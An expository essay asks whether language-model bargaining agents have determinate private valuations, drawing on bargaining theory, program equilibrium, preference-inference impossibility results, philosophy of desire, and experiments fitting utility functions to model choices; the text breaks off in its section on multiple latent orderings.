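# Does a learned AI agent have a determinate private valuation?

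## What a private valuation is and where an AI agent could hold one

In the economics of bargaining, a private valuation is what a good or deal is worth to one party, which that party knows and the others don't. Economists who model haggling, auctions and contract talks usually start by assigning each participant such a number, then work out how the participants will behave. People and firms now also delegate negotiations to software agents built on language models. It is much less clear that such an agent has a number of its own, or that anyone could find it by inspecting the agent.

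### One trade with two hidden limits

Suppose the buyer of a second-hand bicycle will pay at most 70 and the seller will accept no less than 40. These limits are their reservation prices. Any price from 40 to 70 leaves both at least as well off as they would be without a deal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), in which language models bargain over trades of this kind, calls that interval the zone of possible agreement. Its width, here 30, is the gains from trade. At a price of 50, the buyer gains 20 and the seller gains 10. At 80, the buyer would be 10 worse off than without a deal.

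Bergemann and colleagues treat "reservation price" and "private value" as synonyms, and in the bicycle sale the two are equal. But they can differ. If the bicycle is worth 70 to a buyer who has seen an identical one down the road for 60, the buyer's valuation is 70 and their reservation price is 60. The gap can be wider with AI agents, because someone may give an agent a price limit even if the bicycle is worth nothing to the agent.

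Because neither party can see the other's limit, the seller has a reason to ask for more than his limit and the buyer has a reason to offer less than hers. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) works out what is lost as a result. Suppose each party thinks the other's limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and both name a price at the same moment. If the buyer's price is higher, the bicycle changes hands at the average of the two; otherwise the seller keeps it. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only their own strategy, the seller asks for two thirds of his limit plus 25, and the buyer offers two thirds of hers plus 8.33. If his limit is 40 and hers is 70, he asks 51.67, she offers 55, and they trade at 53.33. If her limit is 60 instead, she offers only 48.33 and the sale falls through, although there were gains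 of 20 to share.

That equilibrium comes from earlier work by Chatterjee and Samuelson. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, with these beliefs, no other bargaining rules produce larger gains on average, unless an outsider subsidises the trade or the rules compel someone to take part. Their model assumes that each individual "knows his own valuation at the time of bargaining", which is the assumption in doubt for a language model.

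The calculation needs beliefs as well as limits, and game theorists had got stuck on the beliefs. The buyer's offer depends on what she expects the seller's limit to be, on what she thinks he expects hers to be, on what she thinks he thinks she expects, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided this regress by supposing that a lottery draws a type for each player before play begins. A type is everything a player privately knows that bears on the game. In the bicycle sale it is just the player's limit, but in richer cases it also includes what the player knows about the other side. Each player sees only his or her own type, but both know the odds of the lottery, which economists now call the common prior.

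Those odds can matter as much as the types do. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through a market in which an established firm cannot tell whether a newcomer is strong or weak. If six in ten newcomers are strong and all of them enter, the firm does best to let them in without a fight. With the same payoffs but fewer than one in three newcomers strong, it does better to fight every one that enters.

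Harsanyi allowed that players may not know their own payoffs. When payoffs depend on facts that no player knows, he averaged over the possibilities. For example, a buyer who cannot tell whether a bicycle will last one year or five assigns a probability to each, and her valuation is the expected worth. A party can therefore be unsure what something is worth and still have a private valuation in the full sense. The method fails only for a party with no settled probabilities or payoffs to average.

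### Programs that read one another

All this machinery exists because people cannot look into each other's heads. Computer programs might be able to do something close to that.

In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the text of the other players' programs as input and outputs that player's action. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 article by Howard. The best-known version is in Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), which builds on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

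His example has two programmers deciding whether to open their private disk space to shared use. Each does better by keeping the disk closed, whatever the other does, yet both prefer two open disks to two closed ones. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and ordinary game theory predicts that both disks stay closed. Suppose instead that each programmer submits a program that opens the disk if the two submitted programs are identical and keeps it closed otherwise. Both disks then open. A programmer who submits anything else finds the other's disk closed and ends up worse off, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz extended this approach to any game. Programs that punish anyone who submits a different program from the one agreed can sustain every outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold that player to.

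Both programmers know all the payoffs in this model, so nothing is private. Still, it seems easy to extend the model to bargaining. If the seller's program can read the buyer's, and the buyer's program contains the most she will pay, she can't pretend that her limit is lower. Clifton's 2019 talk *Open-source learning* relied on the idea that AI systems can tell one another about their reward functions, the formulas that score their actions. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, likewise suggested that computer systems could be far better than people at making their inner workings legible. They brought private information into program games by letting each program choose which counterparts to tell its player's type.

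They wrote that current systems lack the required transparency. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) later described the program game, including its precise reading of the other side's source code, as an idealised framework in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Disclosure also assumes that the player has a type for its program to disclose, and better tools for reading programs would not guarantee that it does.

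With a hand-written program there plainly is. Tennenholtz mentions the proxies that bid for users in eBay auctions as the most famous software agents of the day, and a bargaining program for the bicycle could be just as simple:

```
limit = 70
if price <= limit: accept
else: refuse
```

A seller who reads this file knows the buyer's reservation price. The price is on one line, and the program uses it in every decision. If someone changes it to 60, the program will always refuse a price of 65, however politely the seller asks and whatever else the two sides have discussed.

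### What a language-model agent is made of

An agent built on a language model need not have any such line. Its core is a neural network. Training sets the network's weights, which are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that then stay the same from one conversation to the next. The context is all the text the model receives when it runs, including its instructions, the description of the bicycle and the offers so far. As the network processes a context, it computes more numbers, called activations, which depend on that context.

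The network uses its activations to compute a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. The software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same agent with the same context may accept 68 on one run and refuse it on the next. The model also takes on a persona, a character that depends on the context and is by default a helpful assistant. A few lines of instruction can replace the assistant with a stingy dealer or an eager collector without changing any weights.

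The seller learns almost nothing from reading the code of such an agent. The code is generic and multiplies and adds whatever weights the operator loads, so the same file can run a model that haggles hard or one that gives in at once. For a language-model agent, the "program" in a program game therefore has to include the weights. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) count model weights among the things that can serve as a program. They add that in practice a counterpart may be able to query a deployed model but not see its weights.

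*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's weights as opaque to other agents, even when they are available. Feeding one network's weights into another takes too much computation, and it is unclear how the second network should interpret them, because many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. Lin, Zhu and colleagues instead have language models write strategies as source code, which other models can read. They tested this on simple coordination games and a foraging task. An agent that did the same for the bicycle would again have an explicit line such as "limit = 70", but the line would not explain why the model wrote 70 rather than 90.

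The valuation of 70 might be in the weights. Training on a great deal of text about bicycles and their prices could leave a network consistently inclined to accept any price up to about 70, whoever is using it. Such a valuation would hardly be private, because every copy of a model has the same weights. A seller who knows which model the buyer uses, and can get access to it, can make offers to another copy and see where it stops accepting.

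The valuation might instead be in the context. The principal (the person or firm the agent acts for) may have typed "pay no more than 70" into the instructions. Bergemann and colleagues likewise give each of their bargainers a limit. This fits Harsanyi's scheme well. Garrido-Merchán describes an agent's type in an actual implementation as whatever that agent observes at the start and the others do not, such as its goal or its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). In this case, a seller who obtained the model's weights would learn nothing about the limit. He would need the buyer's instructions, a few lines of plain text that are much easier to keep secret than a widely used model.

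The last possibility is that the number exists only in the principal's head. She asks for a bicycle at a decent price and never mentions 70, perhaps because she hasn't decided on a figure. In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two principals send AI assistants to agree on a meeting time, and the preferences over time slots belong to the principals. If the assistants haven't been told those preferences in full, inspecting all of their weights and context will reveal at most a guess at them.

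The three places can also hold different values. A principal who would pay up to 80 may write 70 to be safe, and a network that training has made agreeable may accept 75 anyway. A seller who wants to predict what the agent will accept needs to know which of these numbers, if any, determines the decision.

### Four tests

We call a valuation determinate if it stays the same across contexts and ways of asking, and if it governs what the agent accepts. The valuation set by the line "limit = 70" is determinate. Whether a language-model agent has a comparable valuation depends on four questions that experiments can help answer.

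An experimenter can test whether the agent's answers fit one scale by asking whether it would pay 60 for the bicycle, asking for its highest price, and offering it a choice between the bicycle and a lamp. If one number for each item predicts all the answers, the agent behaves as though it had a utility function, an assignment of numbers to outcomes that represents its preferences. An agent that prefers the bicycle to 65 in cash, the cash to the lamp, and the lamp to the bicycle fits no scale. Random sampling makes the test harder to interpret, because an agent that accepts a price of 69 on some runs and refuses it on others may still have a scale with some noise around it. Only many repetitions can distinguish that case from the lack of any scale.

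Some changes of context should alter an agent's valuation of an item, such as rust on the item or news of a clearance sale nearby. Others should not, such as the order in which the experimenter lists the options or an earlier chat about cooking. Personas are harder to classify. Suppose a model keeps to one price limit when it plays a stingy dealer and a different one when it plays an eager collector. It would then be fair to say that the valuation belongs to the persona, and a seller who had studied the model under one persona would have learned little about the other.

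*Does something inside the network represent the scale and drive choice?* To test this, a researcher would look for a quantity in the activations that rises and falls with what the agent will pay, then alter it and see whether the agent's acceptances shift. The alteration is necessary because a network may well contain a figure for the usual market price of a bicycle that has no influence on what it accepts. Consistent answers are not sufficient evidence, since an agent could in principle produce them from a large stock of memorised replies without computing a value. This is also the test that matters most for the hope of ending private information by inspection, because an inspector who cannot find such a quantity can only question the agent and watch what it does.

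An agent told to pay no more than 70 might give consistent answers, hold to them under pressure and even show some trace of the number in its activations, though the valuation is its principal's. Deleting the instruction helps show whether the agent also has a valuation of its own. If the threshold disappears, the agent was relaying its principal's valuation. If the agent still stops at some steady price, that price is a candidate for its own valuation, and may have influenced its decisions while the instruction was in place. The result determines what a common prior would have to describe. If agents only relay limits, a seller needs to know how those limits are distributed among the people who send them. If agents have values of their own, the seller also needs to know which model he is dealing with.

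## What can be inferred from an agent's code in principle

Suppose someone selling a bicycle has the weights and instructions of the buyer's agent, and enough computing time to run it on every possible offer. He can list the prices it accepts. To infer from that list what the bicycle is worth to the agent, he also needs to know how the agent's values lead to its choices, which he can't learn from the list.

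*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that such a list does little to determine an agent's preferences. The paper addresses inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system tries to learn what people want by watching what they do. People make systematic mistakes, so their choices are an unreliable guide to what they want. The proofs use no facts about human beings, so they also hold for a bargaining program.

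### Planners and rewards

In this model, an agent has a policy, π, which gives the action it takes in every situation it could face. Its reward function, R, rates how good each action is in each situation, from −1 to 1, by the agent's own standards. Its planner, p, turns the reward function into the policy and contains all of the agent's reasoning and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if p(R) = π, meaning that an agent with that planner and reward function would behave exactly as this one does.

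The observer knows the whole policy π from the start, so watching the agent for longer can't help. The remaining task is to split π into a planner p and a reward function R. By Theorem 1, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

The proof uses a planner p that returns the policy π whatever reward function R it receives, so p(R) = π for every R. By the same theorem, any planner that can produce π produces it from some reward function. A policy therefore rules out some planners but no reward functions.

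Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which actions are best, and this ambiguity is harmless because the order of preference stays the same. The same actions may also be best under two different reward functions in one environment, but an observer can tell the functions apart by watching a rational agent in enough other environments. No amount of observation resolves the ambiguity in Theorem 1, because the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is.

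Acting on a wrong guess about the reward function can lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that if a helper has no idea which reward function is the true one, then whatever the helper does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss possible.

### One threshold, three valuations

Suppose a program accepts any price for the bicycle up to 70 and refuses anything higher. Call the bicycle's worth to the buyer, minus the price, the buyer's gain. The program would behave this way if it valued the bicycle at 70 and accepted any gain of zero or more, if it valued it at 100 and required a gain of at least 30, or if it valued it at 40 and accepted losses of up to 30. In general, a buyer with valuation v and minimum gain m accepts prices up to v − m, so its acceptances reveal only that difference.

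All of these buyers are plausible. The one who values the bicycle at 100 may know of a shop that sells the same model for 70, so walking away is worth 30. The one who values it at 40 may find it hard to refuse a persistent seller. Describing this second buyer's value as 40 is itself a choice, because an observer could count the relief of not having to refuse as part of what the buyer gets for the money, which would make the deal worth 70 to the buyer.

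For some purposes the seller doesn't need to know the buyer's valuation. Suppose the protocol, the rules for making and answering offers, lets him name one price that the buyer must accept or reject. His expected gain is the price minus his own limit, multiplied by the probability that the buyer accepts. The buyer's valuation doesn't appear in that formula. A seller with a limit of 40 should ask 70, and will gain 30, whichever of the three buyers he faces. He can also ignore the valuation if the buyer's answers are partly random. If the buyer always accepts 60 but accepts 70 only half the time, he should ask 60, because he gains 20 for certain instead of 15 on average. The acceptance rule, which gives the probability of acceptance for each offer in its context, is enough to predict play under this protocol and to choose the best price.

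The three buyers behave differently when the protocol changes. If the rival shop closes, the buyer who was holding out will pay up to 100, while the buyer who values the bicycle at 70 still stops at 70. If the seller must give refunds for a week, the buyer who overpaid under pressure may return a bicycle that cost more than 40. Their offers also differ when both sides name a price at the same time, as in the game Myerson and Satterthwaite analysed, where a buyer in equilibrium offers two thirds of the valuation plus 8.33.

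| Bicycle's worth to the buyer | Smallest gain the buyer accepts | Buyer's gain at a price of 60 | Gains from trade if the seller's limit is 40 | Offer when both name a price at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 55 |
| 100 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 75 |
| 40 | −30 | −20 | 0 | 35 |

In that game, a seller with a limit of 40 asks 51.67, so he trades with the first two buyers but not the third. Knowing which prices the program accepts when the seller makes the only offer would not have let him predict which result he would get.

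These predictions depend on the planner as well as the valuation. A buyer might always subtract 30 from an item's worth before considering prices. If that buyer valued the bicycle at 100, they would bargain under every protocol just like someone who values it at 70. The difference between the two valuations would not affect any deal, but it would affect an economist's calculation of the gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite rank bargaining rules by their average gains, which can't be calculated from thresholds alone. If the seller's limit were 50 and the bicycle were worth 40 to a buyer, a sale at 60 would destroy 10 of value, although both had agreed to it.

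Watching the agent under many protocols would show the seller more of its policy, but it would not settle the matter, because Theorem 1 applies to the longer policy too. If the agent starts to accept 95 when the rival shop closes, the seller can infer that the bicycle was worth more than 70 to it all along only if he assumes that the closure left the bicycle's worth unchanged and that the agent reacted sensibly to losing an alternative. Both assumptions are reasonable, but neither comes from the observations.

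### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

When several hypotheses fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Here that would seem to favour a valuation of 70, which needs one number where the alternatives need two. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simplicity isn't enough to infer what the agent values. They measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, which they describe as the most general formal version of Occam's razor they know of. They construct three pairs that are very simple, fit any policy and give no information about what the agent values.

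One pair combines a reward function that is zero everywhere with the planner from the proof of Theorem 1, which ignores the reward function it is given. In the bicycle example, this pair describes an agent that accepts prices up to 70 even though it cares about nothing.

Another uses a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function gives 1 to whatever the policy prescribes and 0 to everything else, so this agent's only desire is to follow its own policy. At a price of 65, accepting scores 1 and refusing scores 0. At 75, refusing scores 1 and accepting scores 0.

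The last pair reverses both the rewards and the planner. Following the rule earns −1 and breaking it earns 0, but the planner always takes the action with the lowest reward, so the agent always follows the rule even though it dislikes doing so.

All three degenerate pairs are close to the simplest compatible pair possible. Applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward function gives the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair takes only a few lines of code to build from the policy, such as a loop that finds the action with the largest reward.

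Reversing both the reward and the planner also works on sensible pairs. For example, one pair describes a buyer who values the bicycle at 70 and accepts any gain. If we flip the sign of every reward and have the planner flip the signs back before it plans, the new pair describes a buyer who wants to be overcharged but always acts against that aim. It fits the same behaviour, and its description is only a few symbols longer.

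These results depend partly on the programming language, which determines how long a program is. Someone could invent a language in which their favourite pair takes a single character, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the proofs to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as finding a maximum are short. They also consider measures that count running time as well as length, and find that the problem remains.

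A larger gap is that they prove the degenerate pairs are simple but only conjecture that the right pair is more complicated. They support the conjecture by arguing that an accurate account of human bias needs a great deal of detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would have to include the size of every such effect. A critic could answer that a complicated description of someone's goals and biases might still be the shortest way to generate their behaviour.

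The critic is probably right about a program as small as the bicycle buyer, because "worth 70, accept any gain" is about as short as a description can be. But this doesn't help the seller much. A difference of a few symbols in length could disappear in another programming language, and if he always prefers the shorter description, he will be wrong about every buyer who really is holding out for a margin.

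Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers must supply "normative assumptions" about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about one another's motives. On this account, they agree because they share such assumptions, which they can't have learned from observation alone.

### What the code adds

The discussion so far treats the agent as a list of inputs and outputs. A seller who has the code can also see how the agent computes the outputs from the inputs, and two programs with the same outputs may compute them differently.

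In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which this helps. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has to call or fold. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and think Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him with a big win, and infer from his confidence that he has them. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but each leads her to call when combined with the corresponding belief about Bob's hand.

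They then write out two programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Readers will conclude from the first program that Alice wants the money, and from the second that she wants Bob.

The bicycle program could be just as revealing:

```
value = 100
margin = 30
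if value - price >= margin: accept
else: refuse
```

This program accepts the same prices as one with the single line "limit = 70", but if its variable names are accurate, a reader also learns that the buyer is holding out for a lower price. If "margin" is renamed "delivery", the program describes a bicycle that is worth 100 at the buyer's door and costs 30 to deliver, so the valuation is 70. The computer carries out the same subtraction and comparison in both cases. Armstrong and Mindermann make this point about Alice's programs, which reveal her wishes only if variables and functions mean what their names suggest.

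An inspector can test a name against the rest of the program. If another part of the code sets the second number from a courier's quote, it is a delivery cost. If the number rises when there are more rival sellers, it looks more like a margin. Such tests still rest on assumptions about how costs and margins behave, but modest ones that most people would accept.

Deliberate mislabelling is harder to deal with. A programmer can take the rule "accept up to 70", write a function called "reward" that returns 1 for whatever the rule prescribes, and have the program maximise it. The code then contains a labelled reward and a planner that pursues it, but these are just the greedy pair from the previous argument. A buyer who wanted to hide a valuation of 100 could publish this version. This would not hurt the seller with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, because he can still run the program and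 find the threshold. Similarly, the programs in Tennenholtz's disk-sharing game require information only about the other program's code and behaviour, not about what its author wanted.

A trained network has no variable names to check. Training adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting text, and then to make it produce responses that people or other models rate highly. Because both stages score the output, they don't require the network to keep its values separate from its planning, or to store a value for the bicycle at all. A rope breaks at a certain load although no part of the rope contains that number. An agent's threshold could be the same kind of fact, the point at which many small influences happen to balance. The seller could then find the threshold of 70 by running the agent at one price after another, even though the number isn't stored anywhere in the network.

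The training code contains an explicit objective, such as the error in predicting the next word, but this doesn't by itself establish what the agent values. The software uses the objective to adjust the weights, and once the weights are fixed, the model runs without computing it. A prediction error also doesn't assign a price to a good such as a bicycle.

Networks may still have a separate part for values. Training might produce one if it were an efficient way to get good outputs. Researchers can look for it with probes, which are simple functions trained to read a quantity off a network's activations, but they have to decide what to look for. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) cites work on a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers described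 the board in terms of black and white or in terms of whose turn it was. A researcher looking for "what the bicycle is worth" also has to choose how to describe that quantity.

### What would make one valuation the true one

What it takes to have a valuation determines whether the seller has missed a fact or there is no further fact to find. Philosophers have argued at length about desire, which is closely related to valuation.

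Interpretationism, a view associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, list three marks of a good explanation. Its predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances that can be specified independently, and are easy to derive. A desire for coffee explains why someone buys a cup, and it predicts that they won't want another after drinking several. An apple's "desire" to fall predicts nothing, because the only way to tell when the apple has it is to wait for the apple to fall.

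The degenerate pairs fail in the same way as the apple, because the claim that an agent wants to follow its rule yields no predictions until someone supplies the rule. This gives interpretationists a reason to reject such pairs that a preference for short descriptions doesn't provide. They can also deny that the buyer longs to be overcharged. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defines desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A buyer who reliably turns down high prices has no such disposition towards being overcharged. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, these grounds for rejection are normative assumptions, but they come with the concept of desire and aren't peculiar to one observer.

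For an interpretationist, the choice between 70 and 100 depends on how the agent behaves in other circumstances. If a valuation of 100 correctly predicts what happens when the rival shop closes, and 70 doesn't, then 100 is the better explanation. If the two predicted equally well in every circumstance that could arise, an interpretationist would have no other way to distinguish them, and there would seem to be no answer to which is correct.

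On this view, an observer can still be wrong about an agent's valuation. Lederman and Mahowald stress that people can be mistaken about whether an explanation is good, as someone would be if they decided that the early chatbot ELIZA had beliefs because it fooled them for an hour. The view also allows that an agent may have no valuation. A model that invents a fact about someone may still have beliefs if its further answers fit the invention, but at some point radical inconsistency makes the attribution useless. By the same standard, an agent that pays 80 for the bicycle under one wording and refuses to pay 50 under another has no valuation of it. A network whose threshold resembles a rope's breaking point may have one, because interpretationism doesn't require any particular internal part.

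Representationalism, which Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske advocated, holds that a desire is an internal state that represents something and has the right influence on the rest of the system. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) discuss it alongside interpretationism in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* and ask whether language models have internal representations and whether they have stable dispositions to act. If representationalism is right, two agents that behave identically in every situation can still have different valuations, because one has a state that represents 70 and the other a state that represents 100. The view also implies that an agent with no state that represents the bicycle's worth has no valuation of it, even if it accepts offers consistently.

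The state has to affect what the agent does. In the 2024 preprint of the same paper, Goldstein and Levinstein describe how a probe could mislead. It might recover the list of moves from the Othello network's activations and compute the board from that list, even if the network never computed the board. A probe for the bicycle's worth could likewise recover the bicycle's description and compute a value from it, which is another reason to alter the activations and see whether the agent's acceptances change.

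Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models have internal representations, but leave open whether they have the dispositions that desires require. They expect the matter to be easier to settle for representationalists, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals. Friedman and Duede doubt that access is enough. They compare believing a claim with merely accepting it, or treating it as good enough to act on for now. Both states guide behaviour, and the way to tell them apart is to see whether the person still relies on the claim when more is at stake. The same problem arises with prices. A state that raises an agent's offers might represent what the bicycle is worth or what a buyer in this conversation is supposed to pay, and only a change of circumstances would show which.

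Both views face a problem if an agent's behaviour varies too much with the wording of its instructions. Goldstein and Levinstein call this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have desires, and they sketch two replies. The first is that each conversation may create a new agent with its own desires, so a valuation could be definite but last only as long as the conversation. The second is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the variation. The agent's price for the bicycle would then be its guess at what the user would want, so the seller would mainly want to learn about the user.

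They also note that agents get their objectives from a user's prompt, so any desires one attributes to the agents derive from those instructions. They mention, but don't pursue, the more radical possibility that there is "just no determinate fact of the matter" about how existing concepts of mind apply to such systems.

To find out whether an agent values the bicycle at 70, both interpretationists and representationalists have to look at its choices about other things. For an interpretationist, a valuation is a pattern across many choices. A representationalist needs the pattern too, because an internal state that didn't guide the agent's other choices would be a poor candidate for its valuation of the bicycle.

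## Experiments with repeated choices between pairs

A single price threshold isn't enough to determine what the bicycle is worth to an agent, but choices among hundreds of unrelated things are harder to explain without some kind of scale. Researchers have therefore given language models long series of choices between two options and checked whether assigning one number to each option can account for the choices. One group concludes that the more capable models have coherent utility functions, while another concludes that models often switch between several orderings. Part of this disagreement comes from the groups' different assumptions about noise.

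### Fitting one scale to 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case that language models have real valuations. They assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, receiving $500,000, spending six hours helping an author revise a novel, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models, 18 open and five proprietary, and asked which outcome each model would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B".

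Each model answered each question 20 times, ten times with the outcomes in each order. Because there are 124,750 possible pairs, the researchers asked each model about only 8,965 of them. Their software concentrated on pairs whose outcomes looked close in value or had appeared in few comparisons so far.

They summarised the answers with a Thurstonian model. This is a random utility model, in which choices follow utilities plus random noise. Each time an outcome x comes up, its utility is a fresh draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), and the agent picks whichever outcome has drawn the higher utility. If the draws are independent, then

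```
P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )
```

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose a bicycle has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6, and a lamp has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.8. The square root is then 1, and the agent picks the bicycle with probability Φ(0.8), or 79% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the 500 means and 500 standard deviations that best reproduce the observed percentages.

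A utility model with 1,000 adjustable numbers might fit accidental patterns in the answers, so Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on randomly chosen pairs left out of the fitting. They report that in 92.0% of these pairs, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, usually chose the outcome with the higher fitted mean. When they fitted utilities to answers generated by coin flips, the figure was 50.3%.

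They also sampled triples of outcomes and estimated how often the preferences form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), which is inconsistent with ranking the outcomes on a single scale. They report a rate below 1% for the largest models, though the value they give for GPT-4o works out to about 2.5%. The rate for random answers is 33%.

### What changes with scale

A utility function that represents an agent's order of preference may not describe how the agent handles risk. Harsanyi's averaging requires the expected-utility property, which means that the utility of a lottery equals the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if receiving $100 has a utility of 1 and receiving nothing has a utility of −1, an even chance of either should have a utility of 0.

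To test the property, Mazeika and colleagues included lotteries among the outcomes. They compared the utility that a model's choices implied for each lottery with the average utility of its prizes, weighted by probability. Some lotteries stated the probabilities, while others required the model to supply them. For example, the utility of "a Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" should match an average over the possible candidates.

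All these measures improved with scale. The researchers gauged scale by each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects.

| Measure | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Held-out choices predicted by the fitted utilities | 0.76 |
| Average share of answers going to the favoured outcome | 0.87 |
| Probability of a cycle (logarithm) | −0.79 |
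| Error in the expected-utility property, stated probabilities | −0.87 |
| Error in the expected-utility property, unstated probabilities | −0.68 |

These correlations don't separate the effect of a model's size from the effect of better training, since both raise exam scores. The models all date from 2024 or earlier. If the trend has continued, models from 2026 should be even more coherent, but that is an extrapolation.

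Another experiment tested whether models value things for what they lead to. The researchers wrote 20 scenarios. In one, Bob can work hard for a promotion or not, and each choice carries some chance of promotion and some chance of burnout. More capable models' utilities for starting points, such as working hard, better matched the value of the outcomes those starting points were likely to produce. The match was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, so that hard work made promotion less likely. A bicycle is valuable mostly for what one can do with it, so a valuation of it should likewise depend on what it makes possible.

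The more capable models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because they learned from overlapping text. If so, a seller without access to the buyer's model could learn something about its preferences by questioning a different model, and any valuation the buyer's model had would be even less private.

### The price of a car

A determinate valuation has to stay the same however someone asks about it. Mazeika and colleagues repeated the procedure with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with reworded questions, with relabeled options, and after long stretches of unrelated programming text. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. These tests changed the wording and surrounding text, and the utilities may be less stable when the task changes, because that shifts the rates at which models trade one good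 for another.

The order of the options had a larger effect. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. In both orders, it chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000.

This comes close to measuring a reservation price. GPT-4o behaves as though a car is worth more than $1,000 and less than $10,000, and at $3,000 its choice depends on the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model that always picks "A" is indifferent but has to give an answer. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into an even split. As evidence for their interpretation, they show that this averaging makes the fitted utilities predict new choices better across a wide range of models.

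The argument is plausible, and we would expect a buyer with a valuation to be indifferent at some price. But that buyer has only one break-even price, while an agent whose answer depends on the order of the options has a band of prices in which the seller can secure the sale by listing it first. The three sums tested don't show how wide that band is. Averaging also hides its width, because the Thurstonian model then treats answers that are predictable from the order as random noise.

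### Answering questions and maximising utility

A utility function can fit a model's multiple-choice answers well even if the model doesn't maximise utility. An agent maximises utility if it chooses actions for their outcomes, whereas a model could give consistent answers about kayaks and money because its training text is consistent about what people want. Economists make a similar distinction between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which they show by acting. Mazeika and colleagues say their method mainly measures stated preferences.

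The researchers' best reply is an experiment with open-ended questions. They asked, for example, which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire if it could save only one. The model answered without a list of options, and the researchers checked whether it had named the painting with the highest utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time, and this rate correlated with MMLU scores at 0.87.

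This makes it unlikely that the utilities are an artefact of the "A or B" format. A museum has many paintings, so a model that named one at random would rarely pick the top one. Still, the model was only saying what it would do, with no painting at risk. The result shows that two ways of asking for a preference agree fairly well, but not that the preference determines what the model accepts when it acts for someone, which is what a seller needs to know. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the Thurstonian procedure on 136 to 168 outcomes in each of several domains and reports a gap between models' utilities and their behaviour.

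The questions also differ from offers because each outcome is a piece of news about the world, and the prompt doesn't specify what else is true. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model that believes cancer has already been cured may place little value on learning that it has been. Similarly, a model's answer about a bicycle depends on whether it assumes that it, or the person it works for, already has one.

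### Several orderings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, reject the idea of a single scale. They tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared pairs drawn from 50 items in each of four tasks. They chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the US city with more inhabitants, and the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life. The car dilemmas come from Moral Machine, a large online experiment with human participants. Every pair appeared in both orders and under four versions of the instructions, with random letters as labels.

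Their usual point of comparison is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item i a score θ(i) and sets

```
P(i over j) = e^θ(i) / (e^θ(i) + e^θ(j))
```

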